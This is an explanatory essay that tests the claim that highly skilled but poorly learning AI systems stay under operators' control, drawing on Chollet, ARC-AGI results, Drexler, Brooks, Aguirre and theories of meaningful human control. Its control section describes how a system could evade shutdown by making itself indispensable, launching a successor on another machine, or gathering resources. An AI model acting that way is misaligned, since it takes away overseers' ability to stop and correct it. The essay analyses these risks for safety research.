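# The claim that skilled but non-intelligent AI systems remain controllable tools

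## Skill and the ability to learn

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do one task extremely well and still be very bad at learning another. Some researchers therefore distinguish skill, meaning how well a system performs a given task, from intelligence, meaning how readily it learns unfamiliar tasks. According to a safety claim based on this distinction, an AI system with vast skill but little capacity to learn is only a program, so the people who run it stay in control of it. The distinction comes from psychology, where researchers used it to describe people long before anyone applied it to machines.

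The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided human ability into crystallized and fluid. Crystallized ability is what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary or the times tables. Fluid ability is what a person uses when nothing they have learned fits the problem. An accountant uses crystallized ability to fill in a familiar tax form, and fluid ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar card game by watching others play.

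In people, skill is decent evidence of an ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and probably could have learned much else the same way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that this inference does not hold for machines. His example was OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play and which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

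A developer can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, by writing knowledge into a system or by giving it practice. The extreme case is a lookup table. Suppose a developer records a good move for a dense enough sample of the situations in a video game, and the program makes the move stored for the situation closest to the current one. The program will play well, but it will have learned hardly anything that would help with a different game.

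### Intelligence as a rate of conversion

Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or learning efficiency. This is how much new skill a system gains relative to its prior knowledge and experience. The definition has four parts.

The scope is the set of tasks used for the comparison. Chollet thinks no intelligence covers every conceivable task, and takes the tasks humans can learn as the natural yardstick. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts on a task. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning that is new to it. Repeating a lesson therefore adds nothing to the experience of a fast learner that has already absorbed it, but does add to the experience of a slow learner that needs the repetition.

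Generalization difficulty is how much the situations in the final test differ from those in training. Telling cats from dogs in new photographs after seeing thousands of similar ones takes little generalization. A robot making coffee in a kitchen it has never seen has to generalize much more. If the simplest program that performs perfectly in training also does well enough on the test, the difficulty is zero and the task provides no information about intelligence.

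In simplified form, the definition is:

**I = average, over all tasks T in the scope, of [ w × θ × G ÷ (P + E) ]**

I is the system's intelligence over that scope, and T is one task in it. The weight w is how much the person measuring values the task, and θ (theta) is the skill level the system reaches. G is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. Chollet's full version also averages over the courses of training a system might go through, weighted by how likely each is.

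Chollet measures G, P and E by the lengths of computer programs, starting with the shortest program that solves the task well enough. P is the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. G is the share that someone would still have to write, given the starting state and the shortest program that was perfect in training. E is the total amount by which each piece of training data could shorten the part still missing when it arrives. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly in general, so the formula is more useful for showing what a fair test must control for than for measuring.

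In an invented example, systems A and B both learn to spot cracked bolts in photographs, and both are right on 95 of every 100 new pictures. A needs ten labelled photographs to reach that level, while B needs ten million. Experience is counted in photographs here, as a rough stand-in for Chollet's units, and each system starts with knowledge worth ten of them. For both systems, w is 1 and G is 0.5.

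- System A: 1 × 0.95 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.02375
- System B: 1 × 0.95 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 10,000,000) ≈ 0.0000000475

The two are equal in skill, but on this one task A is about 500,000 times as intelligent as B. The real gap would probably be wider, because ten million photographs would cover almost every kind of crack and push G for B towards zero. The difference would not show until the factory switched to another kind of bolt. A would then need a handful of new pictures, while B might need millions.

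If A's developers had built in knowledge equivalent to ten million photographs before A saw its first ten, the denominator would be 10,000,000 + 10, and A would score exactly the same as B. Learning from ten examples is impressive only if the learner did not already have nearly all of the answer. This matters a great deal for current AI models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text before anyone gives them a new task.

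Chollet also separates the system that learns from the program it produces. He calls a neural network that has been trained on one game and then frozen by its developers a skill program. He attributes skill to that program and intelligence to the process that made it. This distinction supports the idea of a machine that is skilled but not intelligent. The idea depends on Chollet's definition of intelligence, however, which he does not present as the only valid one. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized some 70 earlier definitions as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that definition, a machine with enough separate skills could count as intelligent no matter how slowly it had learned them.

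### The ARC-AGI tests

The same 2019 paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1 (AGI means artificial general intelligence). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, which limits how much practice helps. The puzzles require only knowledge that humans seem to have from birth or close to it, such as that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. This restriction is an attempt to equalise the prior knowledge of people and machines. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People take about 30 seconds to do a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to do one from the second.

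AI systems did poorly on both tests at first but later did well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

High scores of this kind do not show whether a system learns efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation behind the tests, describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until the model had little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Part of its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour for each number in a grid, although its instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

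ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Most of the games are private and deliberately different from the public ones.

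The score depends on how many actions a player takes the first time they play a game. For each level, the scorers divide a human baseline by the number of actions the AI system took and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. A system that finished every level with about a fifth more actions than the baseline would score about 70%.

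When the foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that an average person finishes every one.

### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%, which means they got little further than the opening levels, if they got that far. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models. Scores then jumped, and people began to disagree about how to run the test.

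The argument concerns the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between moves. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI objected in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that this understated the performance of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. Keeping that reasoning, along with a summary of older material, roughly tripled the score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair.

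ARC Prize has since published results from both kinds of setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves its reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter | Source |
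|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | ARC Prize Foundation |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

Claude Fable 5.2 got the highest score on the standard setup, 81.2%, according to Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on December 4.

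Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, favours the standard score over the adapter score and notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. This is a good reason not to compare one company's adapter score with another's standard score, but a weaker reason to dismiss the adapter score as a measure of learning. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter supplies memory but no hints about the games, and the human testers could also remember their earlier moves. The whole system that an operator (the person or organisation running it) switches on, including the harness, also matters for control.

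The ARC Prize Foundation found that one hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game. Most of the intelligence behind the higher score probably came from the people who wrote the harness.

### Whether current models fit the description

In March 2026 it was easy to call the best AI systems skilled but not intelligent in Chollet's sense, but by December it had become much harder. The leading models now work out unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people need, an ability ARC-AGI-3 was meant to show they lacked.

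A model can also learn while its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) stay frozen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 entry that was built around an openly available model and ran on a single graphics processor. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games. The agents tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of actions, and wrote the confirmed rules and the discarded guesses into files that they could consult later.

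Sceptics still have a case, and its strongest part is the bolt example with the changed number. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves inside the game, but not the text a model trained on beforehand or the thinking it does between moves. P is therefore missing from the sum, and only the novelty of the games keeps it small. If a company trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model would seem to learn quickly while drawing on stored skill. The foundation acknowledges this danger and tries to discount it, but outsiders cannot easily check. In March it also argued that models reason well only where they have plenty of background knowledge and a clear signal of right and wrong, whereas human reasoning is not tied to these conditions.

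Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's claims, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and said the key unknown was how robust its ability would be. He expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it plans a fourth test for early 2027 on whether systems can come up with new ideas.

Many other current models still fit the old description. In ARC Prize's results table for October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles, but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games. Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 89.0% and 0.42%.

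It is therefore disputed whether today's best systems count as "skilled but not intelligent", and the claim about control has to be assessed both as a general principle and as a description of current models. The general principle is that any system with high skill and low learning efficiency would stay under its operators' direction. This could be true even if no leading model still fitted that description. The claim about current models also requires them to be poor learners, which the 2026 scores make doubtful for the strongest ones.

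## The argument from missing intelligence to human control

The general principle, or controllability claim, is that skilled systems that learn poorly remain tools. One has to piece the argument for it together from several authors, most of whom were writing about something else. It runs as follows:

1. A system can have great skill and little learning efficiency.
2. Such a system only reapplies procedures that it stored during training.
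3. A system that only reapplies stored procedures does what its operators direct where those procedures fit, and merely fails where they do not.
4. To resist or escape control, a system would have to cope with situations that nobody prepared it for.
5. So a system with great skill and little learning efficiency stays under its operators' control.

Suppose an ambulance service uses a program that picks the fastest route to each call. Its developers trained it on ten years of journeys in the city, and it beats every human dispatcher. Then the city closes a bridge that was open for all ten years, and the program keeps sending ambulances across it. On this argument, the program cannot work out that the bridge is shut, and for the same reason it cannot work out how to stop the dispatchers from switching it off and using a paper map.

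The conclusion has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, operators fully direct the system, so it either does what they ask or fails to. In the weak version, the system may make mistakes, even harmful ones, but it cannot take control away from people. Defenders of the strong version have to treat an ambulance stuck at the closed bridge as a breakdown, like a flat tyre. Because the dispatchers could still switch the program off, defenders of the weak version can admit that it did something nobody wanted and that a patient may have died as a result.

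Only the strong version depends on premise 3, that stored procedures carry out the operators' directions. For the weak version, if a system can only reapply what it has stored, and escaping would take something it has not stored, then it cannot escape, however badly it behaves otherwise. This assumes that no stored procedure is itself a way of evading control. An objection to premise 3 therefore does not refute the weak version, and proof that operators can always switch a system off would not establish the strong version.

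### Skill without intelligence

Chollet states the first two premises himself. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of more than $1 million for solving the ARC puzzles. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them about it in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. Chollet said that a system can show any level of skill at any task "without leveraging any intelligence whatsoever" if someone can describe the problem and its solution precisely enough. He compared this to insects. Many insects, he said, survive on evolved behaviour that is fixed in their genes and do not need to learn anything, whereas people need intelligence because their world keeps changing.

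Chollet's case for premise 2 concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He said that people use "reasoning" to mean both recalling a known method and applying it to new numbers, and building a new method on the spot from pieces of others when no known one fits. Language models, he said, could do the first but were very poor at the second. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said that models could handle a shift of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed with a shift of nine, which is no harder for anyone who understands the method.

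Patel objected that nobody would say a child who could solve any algebra problem had "memorized" algebra. He also cited Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers when given a dictionary and a grammar book. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data and reused it. This explanation is hard to rule out for any success, because nobody can list the templates a model has stored.

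Chollet also conceded to Patel that people mix memory and reasoning in nearly everything they do, and that language models generalize to some degree. Language models have limited room for what they learn, so they have to compress it into reusable parts. The word "only" therefore makes premise 2 stronger than Chollet's own claim. In posts quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called toby, Chollet said that current AI pairs a very weak ability to deal with novelty with preparation for almost everything it might face. He called this a terrible strategy, because nobody can prepare for everything.

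Chollet qualified his view further in January 2025, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his weblog. He wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has "non-zero fluid intelligence" and so is not running purely on memorized skill, although passing is little evidence of how intelligent it is. By that standard, premise 2 is strictly false even of some systems that learn poorly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, does very well on ARC-AGI-1 but badly on ARC-AGI-3. A defender could reply that its developers may have trained it on masses of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, a trick that Chollet had warned about in 2024. Otherwise the defender has to weaken premise 2 to the claim that a poor learner *mostly* reapplies stored procedures. The argument then depends on how much novelty a system would have to handle to escape control.

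In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the technologist K. Eric Drexler (2019) reached something close to premise 1 by a different argument. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, he noted, but they call an expert intelligent for doing the job well. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, the scientist could still solve hard problems, and people would still call the scientist intelligent. This is a thought experiment for humans, but AI developers routinely train a system and then release a version that need not learn anything more.

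Drexler's distinction differs slightly from Chollet's. Drexler asks whether a system keeps learning while it works, whereas Chollet asks how much experience it needs to learn. A system that picked up its skills from very few examples would be intelligent by Chollet's definition, but its developers could then freeze it so that it stops learning.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue philosophically for something like premise 2. They call language models "plot extenders" because a model continues a storyline begun by the preceding text and cannot find it absurd and step back to question it. People can also thoughtlessly follow someone else's plan, but they can stop and ask whether it makes sense.

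Archer and Suhendra think AI systems lack reflection rather than learning efficiency, and that giving a model tools, a body or the ability to learn from outcomes would not by itself make it reflect. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 would not refute their view, because a player of those games has to work out the goal but does not have to consider whether the game is worth playing.

### From stored procedures to direction

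Premises 3 and 4 are a reconstruction, because Chollet and Patel discussed whether language models lead to AGI, not whether people can control them. Chollet did give an example of a system that fails outside its training. He said a self-driving car that works in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in New York, or in London, where people drive on the left. Such a failure could kill someone, so if premise 3 is to cover this case, "merely fails" can only mean that the car would pursue no aim of its own.

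A factory robot called Baxter illustrates the other half of premise 3, the part about following directions. *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company made Baxter, describes how it works. A person trains Baxter to do a task, which it then repeats. If it drops a part it is carrying to a box, it stops the movement, because there is no point in continuing. If its arm hits a person, it stops and backs off. But it doesn't connect the person in its way with the person who trains it.

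Drexler offers a more general reason to think that people could control very capable systems. People learn from their own experience as they work, and they pass on what they know by teaching. AI systems can do their learning separately from their work. Developers can pool the experience of any number of copies, train a new version on it and send that version out as a download. Each released version can therefore be what Drexler calls "a fixed, stable software object".

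Drexler thinks this matters for control because control depends on fairly predictable behaviour within limits. If people assume that a competent system must always be learning, they will also assume that it is always changing and may be unstable. If they assume that an intelligent system must combine learning with competence, they will expect anything that can learn to have complicated, poorly understood inner states. He thinks both assumptions hide possible solutions, such as building a trustworthy oracle (a system that answers questions) out of several components.

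This falls short of premise 3. A program that never changes will not drift from what its developers tested, but it may still consistently do something its operators did not want. To prevent that, Drexler relies on further design choices, chiefly limiting each system's task, time and resources. He thinks such limits can work even when nobody can interpret the system's internals. In his account, fixed software makes control easier, but someone still has to choose the limits.

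Chollet calls language models a tool, which may seem to supply the missing step. Patel had asked him to imagine that companies recorded the screens of all remote workers, trained models on the recordings, replaced the workers and earned trillions of dollars. Chollet answered that memorization can automate almost anything as long as the situations stay the same. He called language models "an excellent tool for automation" but said that automation is not intelligence, and that people need intelligence as soon as they face change or uncertainty.

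In that remark, "tool" means something useful for a type of work. The controllability claim requires a narrower meaning, in which a tool acts only when someone uses it, stays within bounds its user sets, and leaves the choice of action to the user. The models in Patel's imagined economy would be tools in Chollet's sense but probably not in the narrower one, because in doing the work of millions of people they would make many choices that no user had approved.

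### What escape would take

Brooks comes closest of these authors to stating premise 4. His 2014 essay replied to well-known people from outside AI research who had warned about malevolent machines. Brooks argued that such a machine would need an intention to do something, a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could beat people's, and an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them. He wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, did not give a machine any intentions or goals. He thought the missing abilities would most likely take centuries to develop, and that with spectacular luck AI might have the "intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. He wrote that robots using that AI would be useful tools.

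His best example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his previous company, iRobot. Brooks thought it perhaps had more volition than any other robot of the time. It comes out on a schedule, finds its way around, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it does not distinguish a person from a chair, and it does not know that houses exist. Such a machine will not resist its owner, because it does not register that it has an owner.

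Novelty in premise 4 has to mean situations that a system's designers and training have not covered, as the Roomba also helps to show. It copes well with rearranged furniture, which is a new situation of a sort, because its designers knew that furniture moves and gave it ways of dealing with that.

Chollet's picture of intelligence fits this reading. He compared intelligence to finding a route in a strategy game where part of the map is hidden. A player with the complete map could memorize every path and would not need intelligence. To get from this comparison to premise 4, a defender has to add a claim that Chollet did not make, that a machine trying to escape its operators would be crossing a part of the map that was missing from its training.

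Brooks gives a different reason, which relies heavily on intention. He lists what a machine would need in order to be evil towards people, and the first requirement is that it want something. A machine could learn very quickly and still want nothing. But it could also get out of control without being evil, and that would not require everything on Brooks's list.

Archer and Suhendra argue that the usual idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. It imagines a machine that is intelligent enough to overpower everyone, yet carries out a harmless request so single-mindedly that it ruins them. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice the absurdity and go back to clarify the request. A machine that cannot do so has, in their view, reached the limit of its generality, and they interpret recent incidents this way. Their argument is about whether the machine has made a plan its own, which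 does not settle Premise 4's question of whether people could stop it. A machine might be hard to stop while following a plan it had never questioned. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan also scorns such stories, but in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he blames bad engineering practice and does not appeal to learning efficiency.

### Disagreements about the source of danger

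Chollet may not need the argument from missing intelligence. According to the notes to *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence*, a November 2024 episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he thinks that language models have "near-zero intelligence" but also argues that intelligence itself is not dangerous. In his view, it is a tool for turning information into useful models, and what matters is how people use it. He had already raised this concern about social media in 2018.

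According to the controllability claim, people stay in charge because AI systems lack intelligence. The view that intelligence is only a tool gives a different reason for staying calm. If that view is right, a system with plenty of intelligence would be no more dangerous in itself, and it would not matter whether premises 1 and 2 were true of today's models. The map comparison fits this view, since in it intelligence finds the route only after someone has set the goal.

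Drexler, for his part, cites a 2017 piece by Chollet as an example of complacency. He thinks that sceptics picture runaway progress in AI as the work of a single machine that keeps improving itself, and relax because no such machine is in sight. But AI research is made up of many separate tasks, such as designing chips and developing training methods. If AI systems took over these tasks one by one, progress could speed up enormously without any one system being good at everything. Drexler therefore expects ordinary dangers, including criminal use and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people think. He also regards risky self-improving agents as optional, which is less reassuring than impossible. (An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each step.)

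Readers of the Patel interview disagreed about a similar point in the discussion under toby's post. One wrote that existing models could do economic damage, but that AI safety would lose much of its value to effective altruists if there were no existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Another argued that a collection of narrower systems that together automated science could create such a risk, even if none of them was intelligent in Chollet's sense.

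Archer and Suhendra see the missing ability as a source of risk. Their essay is subtitled "But they still pose risks", and the risk follows from their description of the machine. A system that cannot notice when a plan has become senseless will go on carrying it out. A defender of the controllability claim is reassured by a machine that has no views of its own about its instructions, but Archer and Suhendra worry about that same machine.

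Two hypothetical systems show how these positions differ. Suppose one system learns new tasks as quickly as a person, but wants nothing, does only short jobs within fixed limits, and never questions an instruction. The controllability claim does not cover this system, because it learns well. Drexler would recognize it as the kind of service he recommends, and Brooks would find no malevolence in it. Suppose another system is highly skilled and hardly learns, but its operators give it a vague instruction and let it work for months with no limits on what it may use. The controllability claim covers this system, even though it has none of Drexler's safeguards. Archer and Suhendra would have reason to worry about both systems.

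Brooks and Chollet also differ on how long the missing ability will stay missing. Brooks expected it to take centuries. Chollet was offering prize money to anyone who could help develop it, and he proposed combining deep learning with a search through possible programs for one that fits a few examples. As toby pointed out, if the field lacks only one clever idea, someone could have it tomorrow. Anyone who relies on the controllability claim alone would then lose their reason for confidence, although someone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence as a harmless tool would not.

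## What it takes to control a system

Testing the controllability claim requires a definition of control. An operator who controls a system can specify what it does, predict what it will do, stop it in time, and make corrections that last. The strong version of the claim, that operators fully direct the system, requires all four abilities. The weak version, that the system cannot take control away from people, mainly requires the ability to stop and correct it.

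### Four abilities that can fail separately

Suppose a supermarket manager uses a program to order fresh food, and the only goal it accepts is a sales target. She wants her customers to eat well, but she can't specify that goal. She may still predict correctly that the program will order too many doughnuts, pause it before the order goes out, and permanently cap the number of doughnuts it can order.

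With a different program, she might lose one of the other abilities. She might be able to specify exactly what she wants, to throw away less than 2% of the stock, but fail to predict that the program will achieve this by ordering no fish in the week before Christmas. She can still undo that the same morning and prevent it from happening again. Or she might know that the program sometimes orders ten times too much milk, and an engineer can fix the fault by the next day, but the supplier loads the lorry before she can pause the program. Or she might stop a bad order in time and change the setting, but the next monthly update restores the old one.

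*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) divides the subject in a similar way, into comprehension, instruction and control. It reserves "control" for the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. It treats unplugging a system as a special case because that overrides every other instruction. If an operator could have only one of the four abilities, stopping would probably be a good choice.

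But a stop button often gives people less control than it seems to. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop what is happening. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. The supermarket manager would be in this position if her company had dismissed everyone who knew how to order food by hand. *Human Control* (2023) gives a formal argument that a system can obey every request to shut down and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since even a vigilant person then has no reason to make the request. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that it may be impossible to undo what an agent has already done.

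Lasting correction takes more than a working shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates five conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for a "corrigible" system, meaning one that lets people correct it. The system shuts down when someone presses the button, does not keep people from pressing it, does not try to get it pressed, builds only systems that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job. The fourth condition matters because switching off a program achieves little if it has already started a successor on another machine. A system could meet all five conditions and still have the same fault when switched back on, so stopping and lasting correction need separate tests.

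### Safety, ownership and will

Control is different from safety, though people often treat them as the same. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw can take off a leg, but its user can manage the danger. Someone who deliberately cuts down a neighbour's tree with a chainsaw has complete control of it. A weather balloon that has slipped its rope is out of control but will probably hurt nobody.

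The tiger also shows why owning something is different from controlling it. Its owner may have the only key to the cage and still be unable to call off an attack. Aguirre mentions that the law applies strict liability to wild animals, which means that someone has to pay for the harm even if they were not careless. This rule is useful because an owner may not be able to prevent the harm. Likewise, an operator with legal title to an AI system is responsible for it but may not be able to stop it.

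A machine can get out of control without having a will of its own, as a lorry does when its brakes fail on a steep hill. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. In one of their examples, people swamp the courts with fake evidence generated with AI. Judges then lose some of their ability to run a fair trial, although no machine is trying to take over the court. Rodney Brooks may be right that a robot without intentions cannot be malevolent, but this does not establish that people control it.

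Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than the four abilities. On their view, one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. A delivery company decides which parcels its driver delivers and by when, but the driver decides how to drive. The judges' case shows why it matters whose control is in question, because whoever generated the fake evidence may have directed the AI system perfectly. The controllability claim is only about operators' control, so even if it is true, it offers little to the people affected by how operators use the system.

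### Tools, agents and Aguirre's three properties

The same AI model can be a tool in the strict sense or an agent, depending on how people use it. It is a tool when it drafts a reply to a complaint for someone to read and send. It becomes an agent when a company gives it access to the mailbox and tells it to clear the backlog without checking each reply with anyone. Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents, and people disagree about whether systems tend to move along it. His term "Tool AI" covers both tools in the strict sense and "competent but narrow and controllable agents".

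Aguirre thinks the control problem becomes acute when a system has high levels of three separate properties:

- **Autonomy** is independence of action.
- **Generality** is breadth of scope, together with adaptability.
- **Intelligence** is competence at cognitive tasks.

Aguirre's "intelligence" is therefore close to what Chollet calls skill. The ability to learn new tasks, which Chollet calls intelligence, falls mostly under Aguirre's "generality".

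Aguirre ties the problem to the combination of three properties, and removing them one at a time shows why. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is extremely competent but does nothing else. A broad and competent system that only answers questions leaves a person to decide what to do with each answer. A personal assistant that does all sorts of errands on its own, but is not especially clever, will mostly make mistakes that people can notice and undo. When a system has all three properties, nobody knows in advance what sort of thing it will do, nobody approves its steps, and it may be better than its operators at getting around obstacles. He adds that for almost any goal, a highly competent agent has reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down.

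The weak point of this scheme is that the properties are hard to separate. Aguirre concedes that pushing one very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He expects the worst trouble from systems that combine all the properties, but he also says that systems with only two will take major efforts to manage, so avoiding the full combination does not guarantee control.

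A skilled system that learns poorly could come very close to the combination of autonomy, competence, breadth and adaptability. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of kinds of office work, freezes it, and lets it run a company's accounts unsupervised. It would lack only adaptability. Aguirre attributes the unpredictability of general systems to their breadth. Because its training text contained so many different tasks, GPT-4 developed abilities that its trainers had not predicted. This happened during training, so a model that learned nothing afterwards could still surprise its operators. That is a problem for the controllability claim, which has to treat adaptability as the dangerous part.

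### Meaningful human control

Philosophers developed a more demanding account of control in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement after launch. Many scholars and policymakers agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

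Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It also has to be a system that would have responded correctly if the reasons or facts had been different. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking if every test resembled the training.

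*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes classic engineering as concentrating on the causal link between a controller and a machine. But a car can fail to do what its driver has reason to want even when the steering wheel is firmly connected to the wheels.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse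 it.

A person can be present without controlling a system. Someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on, for example, does not have enough information or options to control anything. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* raises the same problem for supervisors of systems whose pace and scale are far beyond human capabilities. Control is also possible from a distance. A commander who understands a weapon, and sends it only where it will behave as intended, may control it without approving each attack.

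Tracking is close to the ability to specify, and tracing partly involves the ability to predict. Neither condition explicitly requires a stop button, although the purpose of tracing is to have someone who is able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee good behaviour, because a commander can meet them by knowingly using a weapon for an unlawful attack and getting the attack they wanted.

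This account creates a difficulty for the controllability claim because it implies that poor adaptability can be a reason why people *lack* control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the military robots of the time would probably fail the tracking condition, partly because the robots could not adjust to everything that matters on a battlefield, such as the difference between ordinary civilians and civilians who seem to have joined the fighting. In the argument for the controllability claim, such inflexibility counts as mere failure, but for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven it means that the machine has stopped acting on its commander's reasons.

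A defender can reply that people can remove the situations the machine cannot handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest this themselves. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under control if the city gave it a separate lane. But the control then comes from the lane, which is necessary because the car cannot learn.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, proved a limit on what any regulator can achieve. A regulator is whatever responds to disturbances in order to keep an outcome within bounds, as a thermostat does for the temperature of a room. In its simple form, the law says:

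**number of different outcomes ≥ number of different disturbances ÷ number of different responses**

Suppose a packing line can have 12 different faults, and a worker responds to each by pulling one of three levers. Suppose also that the same lever always leads to different end states for different faults. Each end state can then result from at most three faults, one per lever, so the 12 faults must lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 end states. If only one end state is acceptable, the worker must sometimes fail, however skilful they are. With six levers the minimum is two end states, and with twelve it is one.

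Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In bits, the 12 faults have a variety of about 3.58 and the three levers about 1.58. The difference is 2 bits, or four outcomes, as before.

The law assumes that each fault occurs at some point, that the worker makes one response to each, and that each pairing of fault and lever has a fixed result. Its crucial assumption is that no single lever brings two different faults to the same end state. The law gives only the minimum number of end states. If the levers do the wrong things, there may be far more than four, even when the worker foresees every fault. Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a fact about how one can arrange entries in a table, so it cannot establish whether a real machine fits the table.

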